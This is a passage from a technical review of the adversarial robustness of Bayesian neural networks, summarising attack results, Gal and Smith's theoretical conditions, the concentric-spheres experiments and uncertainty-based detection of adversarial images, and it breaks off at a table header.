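A weak attack can easily produce a false advantage. In the FGSM column, FSVI appears to improve robust accuracy by 20 points, but the gap is only 0.4 points under PGD, which is a stronger attack.

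The full results appear to contain a copying error. For dropout on MNIST, the CNN and ResNet-18 have identical FGSM figures, and their PGD figures, 0.52% and 5.20%, differ by exactly a factor of ten. An error here would not affect the conclusion, since both PGD figures are below chance.

### Smaller perturbations

A Bayesian network that fails completely at a radius of 0.3 could still have an advantage at 0.05, so Feng and colleagues repeated the attacks over a range of smaller radii. They also varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training, and compared the highest and lowest robust accuracy that each type of network reached.

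At small radii, these choices and even the random seed made a substantial difference, but the BNNs had no marked advantage over the deterministic networks. At the usual radii, the choices hardly mattered because every network failed. Comparing one BNN with one deterministic network at a small radius can therefore show a gap that the posterior did not cause. Feng and colleagues did not attack the networks from the 2024 paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, so their results do not directly refute the 53-point gap reported there for MNIST at radius 0.1. However, their results make it more important to know how much that gap depends on training settings.

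### Directions that posterior samples share

Averaging protects a BNN only if its sampled networks disagree about which changes to the input are harmful. Define a network's margin as its score for the true class minus its score for some wrong class. Write the gradient of sample $i$'s margin as $\mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the posterior mean gradient and $\xi_i$ is the sample's deviation from it. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin of an average over $n$ samples by

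$$\mu \cdot \delta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \cdot \delta.$$

If the attacker chooses $\delta$ without knowing which samples the defender will draw, the second term has mean zero for every $n$. Averaging over more networks therefore makes the change in the margin more predictable, but no smaller on average.

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, derived this result and tested it on FashionMNIST. They used a form of VI to train a BNN with two hidden layers of 128 units, then attacked it with a single gradient step of Euclidean length 1.5. A single sampled network was 83.0% accurate on clean images and 35.8% accurate under attack. Averaging 100 sampled networks raised these figures to 85.2% and 36.5%, a gain of less than one percentage point in robust accuracy. For a dropout network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 42.6%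 with one sample and 42.8% with 100.

The attacker mainly needs a good estimate of the mean gradient $\mu$. In the FashionMNIST BNN, $\mu$ had a length of about 0.52, and the gradient entries for individual pixels varied between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.032. If all 784 pixels vary equally, the random part of one sample's gradient has a length of about $0.032 \times \sqrt{784} \approx 0.9$. One sample's gradient then has a cosine of about 0.51 with $\mu$, compared with 0.88 for an average over ten samples and 0.99 for an average over 100. This fits Feng and colleagues' observation that ten samples per step were enough, particularly since PGD draws new samples at each of its 40 steps.

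Däubener and Fischer argue that randomness always provides some protection. Even an attacker who knows $\mu$ exactly does not know which networks will classify the image, so the perturbation is not the best one against those networks. This is correct, but only compared with an attacker who knows in advance which networks will be drawn. Not knowing the draw does not change the average damage from moving along $\mu$.

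Attacks on other networks provide further evidence of shared directions. Gubri and colleagues drew approximate posterior samples for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using a version of gradient descent with added noise and periodic restarts. Within a fixed max-norm radius, perturbations computed from these samples fooled an ordinary, independently trained ResNet-50 in 78.7% of cases, compared with 47.8% for perturbations computed from one ordinary network. The advantage persisted for unfamiliar architectures, as perturbations computed from four other architectures fooled an EfficientNet-B0 in 79.4% of cases with posterior samples and 49.7% without them.

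*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also attacked a Bayesian model to fool other networks. The attack's average success rate on ImageNet was about 19 points higher than that of earlier methods. If each network sampled from the posterior were vulnerable only in its own directions, there would be little reason for these perturbations to fool networks that were not sampled. Averaging gradients over the sampled networks helps the attacker because it removes the peculiarities of individual networks and leaves the part they share.

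### Attacking the network at the posterior mean

If the shared part of the gradient is large enough, the attacker may not need to sample. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) set every weight of a BNN to its posterior mean and attacked the resulting deterministic network with FGSM. They then gave the altered images to the BNN, which averaged 50 samples for each prediction.

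On MNIST, this attack was about as effective as FGSM with five posterior samples, but took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. On FashionMNIST, it matched FGSM with seven samples in less than a sixth of the time. The BNNs were CNNs trained with mean-field VI, with clean accuracies of 95.6% on MNIST and 72.0% on FashionMNIST.

The method is exact for a model that is linear in its inputs and weights, because the gradient of the average score is the vector of mean weights. For a neural network it is an approximation that works best when the posterior has one narrow peak. The approximate posterior from mean-field VI always has a single peak, but the exact posterior does not, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections gives different weights with the same output. Averaging the weights of two such networks generally gives a network that computes a different function.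 An attacker would therefore do better to use individual samples against HMC.

The method was also usually weaker than PGD with several posterior samples. PGD on the posterior-mean network overfitted, finding perturbations that worked better on that network than on the BNN.

Däubener and colleagues based their networks on those in the 2020 paper by Carbone and others, and encountered the saturation that the code audit later found. They solved the problem by switching to a loss that uses the logits directly.

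### Better approximations of the posterior

The HMC network matters most in the 2024 evaluation because the theoretical claims concern the exact posterior, but its description is inconsistent. The results list HMC networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, with a clean accuracy of 99.26% on MNIST. The appendix on training describes HMC for MNIST only, with 10,000 training images and an accuracy of around 96%. The HMC network in the code audit has a similar accuracy, 95.89%, so the appendix may describe that network. Feng and colleagues also say the CNN has 100,000 parameters, but the layers they list have at least 430,000.

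The HMC run in the appendix is very short. It takes 20 steps of size 0.001 for each sample, discards the first 100 samples and keeps the next 100. With standard settings for the momentum, a weight that the data do not constrain moves by about 0.02 per sample in a random direction, and so by about 0.2 over 100 samples. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so does the exact posterior for that weight, and the samples cover only a small part of it. Izmailov and colleagues used far more steps per sample to avoid this problem. If the network in the results table came from a similarly short run, its failure is weaker evidence about the exact posterior than the failure of a network from a much longer HMC run would be.

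There are other reasons to doubt that better sampling would help much. The four inference methods approximate the posterior in very different ways, yet robust accuracy on MNIST ranged only from 0.52% to 0.64%. The cancellation theorem covers little on MNIST beyond the black border pixels. Arno Blaas's 2021 Oxford thesis, *On the adversarial robustness of Bayesian machine learning models*, had already compared an HMC network with a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Feng and colleagues report that the thesis found no difference in robustness, and they call this the first negative result for BNNs. They leave open whether larger HMC networks would behave differently.

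### Other priors

A prior that favours small weights should make the output change more slowly with the input. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, which motivated Zhang and colleagues' penalty, is an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. In *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) extended this bound to the average prediction of a BNN trained with mean-field VI and argued that a smaller prior variance lowers the bound.

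They tested this on fully connected networks with three small hidden layers, trained on 5,000 images. At a radius of 0.1, they attacked each BNN with two versions of 20-step PGD and also attacked the network at the posterior mean, then reported the strongest result.

| Prior variance | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 10.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| MNIST, accuracy under attack | 10.0% | 23.6% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
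| MNIST, estimated Lipschitz constant | 0.0 | 28.4 | 55.8 | 224.7 |
| FashionMNIST, clean accuracy | 8.8% | 83.4% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| FashionMNIST, accuracy under attack | 8.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

*Effect of the prior variance, from Blaas and Roberts. The Lipschitz constants are for the logits in the max norm.*

Feng and colleagues' summary of these results as a trade-off between smoothness and fit describes only the narrowest prior. With a prior variance of 0.01, the BNN gave the same output for every image, so it was perfectly smooth but useless as a classifier. Among the networks that learned something, smoother ones were not consistently more robust. On MNIST, raising the variance from 0.1 to 1 doubled the Lipschitz constant but increased accuracy under attack by 7 points.

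Robust accuracy depends on the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant. Doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles both the Lipschitz constant of the logits and the gap between them, so changing a sampled network's label takes exactly the same perturbation as before. Blaas and Roberts considered this explanation but thought the loss on attacked images counted against it, because on MNIST that loss rose with the prior variance, from 3.6 to 6.6 to 18.5. But larger logits also increase the loss on misclassified images, so the rising loss is compatible with the explanation.

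None of these priors gave much robustness. The best MNIST result, 30.9%, is similar to the 33.4% that Bortolussi and colleagues measured for an ordinary SGD network at the same radius, although the two networks had different architectures and training sets. Feng and colleagues used prior variances ranging from 1 for VI to 1,000,000 for FSVI, and PGD broke those networks too.

### Greater width

Wider networks come closer to the limit in which the cancellation theorem holds exactly, but adversarial examples exist in that limit too. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, a paper from 2022, computes them from a formula. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses the fact that gradient descent on an infinitely wide network amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The output $f$ then has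 an explicit gradient. For labels $y = \pm 1$, the best single step in the max norm is

$$\tilde{x} = x - y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big).$$

These networks are not Bayesian, but the same method works for the posterior mean of an infinitely wide BNN, which is also a kernel regression. Its kernel is the Gaussian-process kernel, which *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) describes as the special case of the neural tangent kernel in which only the last layer learns. If the kernel is a function $g$ of the inner product, the gradient of the posterior mean is

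$$\nabla m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\, x_i.$$

This is a weighted sum of the training images, so it has no component orthogonal to their span, as the theorem requires. But it is generally nonzero within the span, and the attacker can compute it without sampling noise.

Experiments with finite networks don't suggest a benefit from size either. In the evaluation by Feng and colleagues, ResNet-18 with VI kept 0.36% accuracy on MNIST and 4.32% on FashionMNIST under attack, slightly less than the small CNN.

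### Larger and pretrained Bayesian models

Most Bayesian methods for large models put a distribution over only a small part of the network. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around a trained network's weights, using the curvature of the loss to set the spread. It needs no retraining when applied to the last layer alone. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that the last-layer version ignores uncertainty about the features the earlier layers compute.

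For two classes, last-layer Laplace cannot change robust accuracy at all. Let $\phi(x)$ be the fixed features and $\hat{w}$ the trained last-layer weights. If the posterior is $w \sim N(\hat{w}, \Sigma)$, the score has the distribution

$$w \cdot \phi(x) \sim N\big(\hat{w} \cdot \phi(x),\; \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)\big).$$

The logistic function is symmetric about a score of zero, so the average probability of the positive class exceeds one half exactly when $\hat{w} \cdot \phi(x) > 0$. The exact predictive mean therefore gives every input the same label as the original network and changes only the confidence. With more classes, some labels can differ, but the average logits still match the original network's.

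Large language models more often use low-rank adapters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, describes how they freeze the pretrained weights $W_0$ and learn a distribution over two thin matrices whose product is a correction to $W_0$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a correction of rank 8, the two thin matrices together have 65,536 entries, 0.4% as many as $W_0$. All posterior samples share $W_0$, so they probably share many vulnerabilities, although a small correction can still change the output a lot.

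Published tests of these methods were not designed to measure adversarial robustness. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports out-of-distribution robustness, meaning accuracy on questions from a different source than the training questions. Its method was the most accurate on five of six such datasets, but the questions were not chosen to fool it.

Recent work that includes attacks uses small networks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* runs 50 steps of PGD against BNNs trained with VI, but on MNIST and small regression problems, and mainly to evaluate adversarial training. Arce and colleagues attack VI networks and deep ensembles on MNIST and notMNIST, a similar dataset of letters, and focus on uncertainty estimates. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, compares a BNN with several other models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using FGSM and ten steps of PGD with a step size of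 1/255. Those ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.04 from its starting point, about an eighth of the usual radius for MNIST. Even under FGSM, the BNN was more accurate on MNIST than the other models only at small radii, and its accuracy dropped significantly at larger ones.

None of these works runs an adequate attack on the predictive mean of a large or pretrained BNN, and nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. The robustness of Bayesian adapters to adversarial inputs is therefore unknown.

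## The argument that an ideal Bayesian network has no adversarial examples

PGD made every BNN that Feng and colleagues tested predict wrong labels, but a wrong label does less harm if the network reports high uncertainty about it. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that an idealised BNN is never both confident and wrong. Their proof assumes that the network respects the symmetries of the data and is uncertain on inputs unlike the data, and it does not involve gradients or their cancellation.

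### Only confident errors count

Gal and Smith count two kinds of input as adversarial. One is a slightly changed version of a confidently classified input that the network confidently assigns to a different class. The other is a "garbage" input, far from the training data, that the network classifies confidently. A prediction is confident if its probability exceeds $1 - \tau$, and they suggest $\tau = 0.1$.

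Feng and colleagues use the standard definition of an adversarial example, which has no confidence requirement. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the true class from 0.95 to 0.15 and raises that of the wrong class to 0.85. The attack succeeds under the standard definition but fails under Gal and Smith's, which requires higher confidence in the wrong class.

The proof is for two classes. Let $p(x)$ be the BNN's probability for class 1, which varies continuously with the input. The invariance condition requires the BNN to give the correct class a probability of exactly 1 on every training input and on every copy of it made by a label-preserving transformation, such as a small shift of a digit. There may be infinitely many copies. The BNN doesn't have to train on them, because an architecture with the right invariances treats them like the originals.

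By continuity, each of these points has a ball around it in which the BNN remains confident and correct. The uncertainty condition is that the epistemic uncertainty $I$ outside all the balls exceeds $H(\tau)$, the entropy of the probabilities $(\tau, 1 - \tau)$. For $\tau = 0.1$, $H(\tau)$ is 0.47 bits.

The theorem follows quickly. An input inside a ball gets the right label. For an input outside the balls, the total uncertainty is at least as large as its epistemic part, so

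$$H(p(x)) \ge I > H(\tau),$$

which means that $p(x)$ lies between $\tau$ and $1 - \tau$. The BNN is therefore not confident there, and no input is adversarial in Gal and Smith's sense.

Without the invariances, the balls would surround only the original training inputs. The BNN would still have no adversarial examples, but its predictions would be uncertain for nearly all other inputs, making it little more useful than a lookup table.

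### How much the conditions assume

Gal and Smith state that they do not prove that such a BNN exists. Read literally, their uncertainty condition can't hold for any continuous network trained on two classes. A point on the edge of the region covered by the balls lies outside the open balls, so its epistemic uncertainty must exceed $H(\tau)$. But points arbitrarily close to it have $p$ above $1 - \tau$ or below $\tau$, so by continuity the total uncertainty at the edge is at most $H(\tau)$. Epistemic uncertainty cannot exceed total uncertainty, so the condition fails there. Such an edge always exists, because $p$ must pass through one half somewhere between the classes.

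One can repair the condition by requiring only that $p$ stay between $\tau$ and $1 - \tau$ outside the balls. But this assumes that the BNN is confident only where it is right, which is nearly the whole theorem. The proof also sets no minimum size for the balls. If they are smaller than the perturbation radius, an attacker can push ordinary images out of them, and a system that refuses uncertain inputs will then refuse those images.

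Bortolussi and colleagues object that the invariance condition is hard to check in practice, since one would have to show that the architecture has all the symmetries of the data. Gal and Smith agree that these symmetries are very difficult to define for real data. Their formal definition makes the condition even more demanding because it counts any map that preserves labels as a symmetry, including one that turns a particular handwritten 3 into any other handwritten 3. A network that classifies all the transformed copies correctly therefore classifies every unambiguous digit correctly, so the condition amounts to perfect accuracy on natural inputs. Gal and Smith suggest using low test error as evidence that a network comes close to meeting it.

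### Digits with a known density

Testing whether uncertainty rises away from the data requires knowing how probable each image is. Gal and Smith built a dataset for which they could calculate this. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs images, to represent each MNIST digit as a point in a plane. They placed a small Gaussian bump on the point for each 0, 1 and 4, and added up the bumps to get a density. They then drew 5,000 random points from this density and decoded them into training images.

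They then used HMC to train a BNN with a small convolutional architecture and measured its epistemic uncertainty on images decoded from a regular grid in the plane. Uncertainty correlated strongly with density, with the posterior samples disagreeing more on less probable images. They also attacked an ordinary network and found that the images became less probable as the attack progressed, even while they resembled the original digits.

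Together these results suggest that a BNN would be unsure about adversarial images. However, every image on the grid comes from the decoder and so lies on a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional input space. An attack can produce images off that surface, and the correlation on the grid is not evidence about what happens there.

Gal and Smith also attacked the BNN directly, using an iterative gradient method with momentum, and compared the attack with random noise of the same size.

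| Network and radius | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Deterministic, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Deterministic, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

*Attacks on the synthetic digits, from Gal and Smith.*

At radius 0.2, the deterministic network gave wrong answers with almost total confidence, while the BNN had become less confident, as the theory predicts. However, noise changed the BNN's labels far more often than the deterministic network's, which fits the poor results that Izmailov and colleagues later found for HMC on noisy images. The attack was also weak. It estimated each gradient of the average loss from a single new posterior sample, which made the gradients noisy, and it was not designed to keep the uncertainty low.

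Monte Carlo dropout did worse. On real MNIST digits, Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from the training data where the HMC network had epistemic uncertainty but the dropout network had almost none. They used these holes in an attack that needs no gradients. It searches a grid in the plane for points far from any training image where the network is confident, then decodes them. The attack produced garbage images with a predicted probability above 0.9 in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a one-step gradient attack, though the sample was only 15 images.

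Averaging four dropout networks filled some of the holes. It reduced the momentum attack's success rate from 37% to 26% at radius 0.1 and from 91% to 79% at radius 0.175. Gal and Smith concluded that BNNs need better approximations of the posterior.

### Two concentric spheres

The symmetry is known exactly for one artificial problem. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had a classifier distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The attacker may move a point anywhere on its own sphere, so the true label never changes.

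A classifier that labels a point "outer" when $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 > 1$ is right everywhere if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 = 0.59$ and 1. At a random point on the inner sphere, each $x_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and errors in individual coefficients hardly matter. If the average is 0.8 but $\alpha_1$ is 1.2, random points get the right label, but an attacker can choose the point $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, where the sum is 1.2 and the label is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues trained a classifier equivalent to this one, up to a rotation of the inputs, on a million points. Its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, yet 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range from 0.59 to 1.

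Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tried Bayesian methods on this task with 1,000 training points. The model was Bayesian logistic regression on the squared coordinates, although Bortolussi and colleagues describe the experiment as using BNNs trained with HMC. The most accurate method was slice sampling, which, like HMC, draws samples from the posterior. The attack searched the whole sphere for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class. Bekasov and Murray then checked that point against a new set of 1,000 samples.

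| Method | Mean probability of true class, clean points | Highest wrong-class probability | Same point, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable weights | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Slice sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Slice sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

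*Results on 500-dimensional spheres, from Bekasov and Murray.*

With slice sampling, the worst point still got the wrong label, but with a probability of only 0.558. This makes it an adversarial example by the standard definition but not by Gal and Smith's. With new samples, the probability of the wrong label fell to 0.205, so the attack had mostly exploited the particular samples it was run against. This is probably because the data determine the average coefficient well but not each coefficient separately, so the coefficients that are too large vary from sample to sample.

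The bootstrap models did not disagree enough, and points that fooled one ensemble also fooled the next. The argument that resampling varies the models only along the manifold can't explain this failure, because the attack stayed on the sphere. Bekasov and Murray think the attack exploits the training method rather than a particular ensemble.

Variational inference with a Gaussian that allows correlations between weights came close to slice sampling, even though it excluded the steep boundaries nearest to the truth. A more flexible version fitted the posterior better but did worse under attack, at 0.678. The Laplace approximation was unsure about every point, so it was safe but not useful.

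The symmetric prior gave the best result. It draws all the weights around a shared, unknown mean, so it favors a roughly spherical boundary. With this prior, the attack found no misclassified points on the sphere, and the model remained fully confident on clean points. This supports Gal and Smith's emphasis on invariance, but Bekasov and Murray could choose that prior because they knew the true boundary was a sphere.

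Other features of the problem favour Bayesian methods. The labels contain no noise, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The model can represent the correct boundary exactly, and the posterior over its 500 weights has a single peak, which makes it much easier to sample from than a neural network's posterior.

Since the attack stays on the sphere, the experiment does not test uncertainty away from the training data, where this model fails badly. Along a ray from the centre, a sampled model's score has the form $ar^2 - b$, where $r$ is the distance. If the model labels $r = 1$ and $r = 1.3$ correctly, $a$ is positive and the score keeps rising with $r$. Nearly all the sampled models therefore classify a point at $r = 10$ as "outer" with more confidence than one at 1.3, although there are no training points nearby. Such a point is a garbage adversarial example by Gal and Smith's definition.

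The spheres also show why low test error is poor evidence for the invariance condition. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $n = 500$, this is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and still only 0.21 at one in a million, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. The proof works for any subset of the sphere, so it applies equally to inputs that a BNN refuses to classify. If the BNN is unsure about 1% of the sphere, an attacker can make it refuse a typical input by moving that input about 0.10.

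### Uncertainty a short step from the data

Gal and Smith's model for the uncertainty condition is a Gaussian process whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and they note that this depends on the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain why. The posterior variance of a Gaussian process is

$$K(x, x) - \sum_i \beta_i(x)\, K(x, x_i),$$

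where the weights $\beta_i(x)$ depend on the training inputs. With the squared-exponential kernel, the first term is constant and the second shrinks with distance from the data, so the variance behaves roughly like a constant minus the data density. For wide ReLU networks the first term varies with $x$, and the kernel doesn't measure distance. D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact posterior of an infinitely wide ReLU network trained on pairs of MNIST digits. It was less uncertain about one FashionMNIST image than about one of the genuine test digits. On two-dimensional data, finite networks sampled with HMC behaved like their infinite limits, so poor inference is not the only cause of misplaced confidence.

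They also argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty off the data can conflict. On data from a periodic function, a kernel that assumes periodicity had about half the test error of the squared-exponential kernel (0.014 against 0.029). But its uncertainty no longer followed the data density, because it extrapolated the pattern confidently in both directions. Gal and Smith's two conditions can conflict in the same way, because a built-in invariance makes the network confident wherever the invariance applies, even in regions that may contain no natural inputs.

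Some guarantees do exist very far from the data. A single ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident as one scales up almost any input. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the limiting confidence below 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig point out in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) that the limit can still be very high, because the mean score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. If the mean grows five times as fast as the standard deviation, their approximation gives a limiting confidence of 99.97%. They fix this by adding a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. By design, this function is negligible near the data, so it does not help against small perturbations.

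A short step away from the data adds little uncertainty when the weights have a Gaussian prior. The first-layer weights keep their prior in directions orthogonal to the data, so a step of length $\delta$ in such a direction adds a random amount with standard deviation $s\delta$ to each hidden unit's input, where $s$ is the prior's standard deviation.

In the earlier model with two weights, the score after an orthogonal step of length $\delta$ has the distribution $N(3, \delta^2)$. At $\delta = 0.3$ the epistemic uncertainty is only about 0.003 bits, and it does not reach Gal and Smith's threshold of 0.47 bits until $\delta$ is about 4.

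A short step in that model is harmless because the average score stays at 3. Directions are dangerous when the average score changes along them and the samples agree, as in the example of 784 weak features. If the attacker in that example lowers every pixel by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the BNN gives the wrong class a probability of 99%, and its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.00002 bits.

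## Detecting adversarial inputs by predictive uncertainty

Selective prediction can detect adversarial examples by having the BNN reject any input whose total or epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold rejects more attacked images but also more ordinary ones. In the example of the 784 weak features, no usable threshold would have detected the attack, but trained networks may behave differently.

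### First tests with dropout and FGSM

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and added up the variances of the class probabilities. For the earlier example of two samples with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), this sum is 0.32, close to the epistemic uncertainty of 0.53 bits, which is 0.37 in natural logarithms. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, expanded the mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, as a series and found that its leading term is proportional to the variance. The dropout detector therefore roughly measures epistemic uncertainty.

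Feinman and colleagues then counted how often an attack raised this uncertainty above its value for the clean image. Two of their attacks repeat FGSM in small steps, as PGD does, and differ only in when they stop.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterative, stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterative, continued well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
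| Saliency map (changes few pixels) | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

*Share of images whose dropout uncertainty rose under attack, from Feinman and colleagues.*

On CIFAR-10, an attack that continued after the label had changed left the uncertainty no higher than before on 96% of the images, even though it did not target the uncertainty. With two classes, the total uncertainty is 0.29 bits when the true class has a probability of 0.95. It rises to 1 bit at 0.5, then falls back to 0.29 bits at 0.05, where the BNN is confident in the wrong label. The epistemic part cannot exceed the total, so it must also fall once the BNN is confident enough in that label.

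Feinman and colleagues detected attacked images with a classifier that combined uncertainty with a second measurement, the density of training images of the predicted class around the input in the network's last hidden layer. They reported AUCs (areas under the ROC curve) of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on a set of house-number photographs. An AUC is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random unattacked one, so guessing gives 50%. Because the classifier used both measurements, these results don't show how well uncertainty works alone. The density fell for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images under the long iterative attack, which probably explains why the classifier's AUC against that attack was 95.4%. Feinman and colleagues also trained the classifier on images from the kinds of attack they tested it on.

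*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared four Bayesian methods on MNIST: mean-field VI, Monte Carlo dropout, VI with correlations within each weight matrix, and a method that updates the posterior one training example at a time. The attack was FGSM on the loss of the prediction averaged over 100 posterior samples, which gives the right gradient for attacking a Bayesian network. Accuracy dropped quickly for all four methods. Total uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and the share of posterior samples that disagreed with the majority label all rose with the size of the perturbation, much as they did under random noise.

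Rawat and colleagues concluded that such measures could serve as detectors, but they did not build one and gave no detection or false-alarm rates. They also used only FGSM, which takes a single step and so often stops where the network's confidence is still low. A later study of dropout networks, *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), found that uncertainty tracked attack strength only within a "low confidence window", where the perturbation is just starting to change the prediction.

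The best measure also depends on the attack, but a defender has to choose a measure before knowing which attack will come. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that measures of epistemic uncertainty were worse than measures of total or data uncertainty at detecting FGSM images, but were the best at detecting PGD images.

### An attack on the dropout detector

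Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, including the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues without its density measurement. With 30 passes per image and a threshold of 0.02, the dropout detector caught 96% of the images from FGSM and the saliency-map attack on MNIST and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of natural images. It caught 75% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's own stronger attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, when the attack was run without any knowledge of the detector.

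They then attacked the classifier and the detector together. They first added "detected" as an extra class for the attack to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. The uncertainty comes from probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single constant could balance it against the other terms in the attack's loss. A less thorough evaluator might have stopped there and reported that the detector was partly robust.

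The second attempt left the uncertainty out of the objective altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ dropout patterns and kept them fixed, which gave $K$ deterministic networks with logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$. For a chosen wrong label $t$, they minimised

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $c$ balances the two terms and $\kappa$ is the margin by which $t$ should win. If every sampled network prefers $t$ by a clear margin, the samples agree, and the variance that the detector measures is small.

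This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed larger perturbations than an attack on an undefended network. On MNIST, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is 0.13 per pixel, less than half the usual radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the average length rose about fivefold to 1.1, or roughly 5/255 per colour value if spread evenly, and the changes were still imperceptible.

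Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". They gave 3.68 as the largest distortion needed to evade any of the defences, although their attack on Feinman and colleagues' density detector had needed 3.81 on MNIST. The density detector did not work on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the attacked images scored as more typical than the originals.

They explain the extra distortion by comparing an attack on a dropout network to a black-box attack. An attacker who doesn't know which units dropout will switch off has to find a perturbation that works on many networks, much like an attacker who has no access to the network. They tested the harder, black-box case by having the attacker train a separate copy of the network on different data, and 90% of the resulting images still fooled the defended network. Raising the average distortion to 4.23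 increased this to 98%. Dropout therefore limits the attacker to perturbations that work across the sampled networks, but enough of these exist for the attack to succeed.

Another of the ten detectors shows why MNIST is a poor test. It used an image's principal components and worked on MNIST only because border pixels are almost always black in unmodified images and slightly brighter in attacked ones. The same difference could make uncertainty look like a better detector than it is. The weights on these black pixels keep their prior spread, so brightening the pixels makes the sampled networks disagree. FGSM changes nearly every pixel it can, including these, but an attacker who knows about the detector can leave them black.

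All of these results concern dropout, a crude approximation of the posterior. According to Feng and colleagues, the first successful attack on Bayesian detection in general came from Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They attacked both the accuracy and uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier, so the weakness was not specific to neural networks.

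### Cats, dogs and three faults in the code

Smith and Gal tested detection on high-resolution photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new output layer, and ran each image through the network 20 times. Because dropout acted only at the end of the network, all 20 passes shared the same image features and could differ only in how the output layer used them.

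The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The attacks were FGSM, iterative FGSM and iterative FGSM with momentum, at max-norm radii of 5 and 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack and radius | Labels changed | AUC, epistemic | AUC, total |
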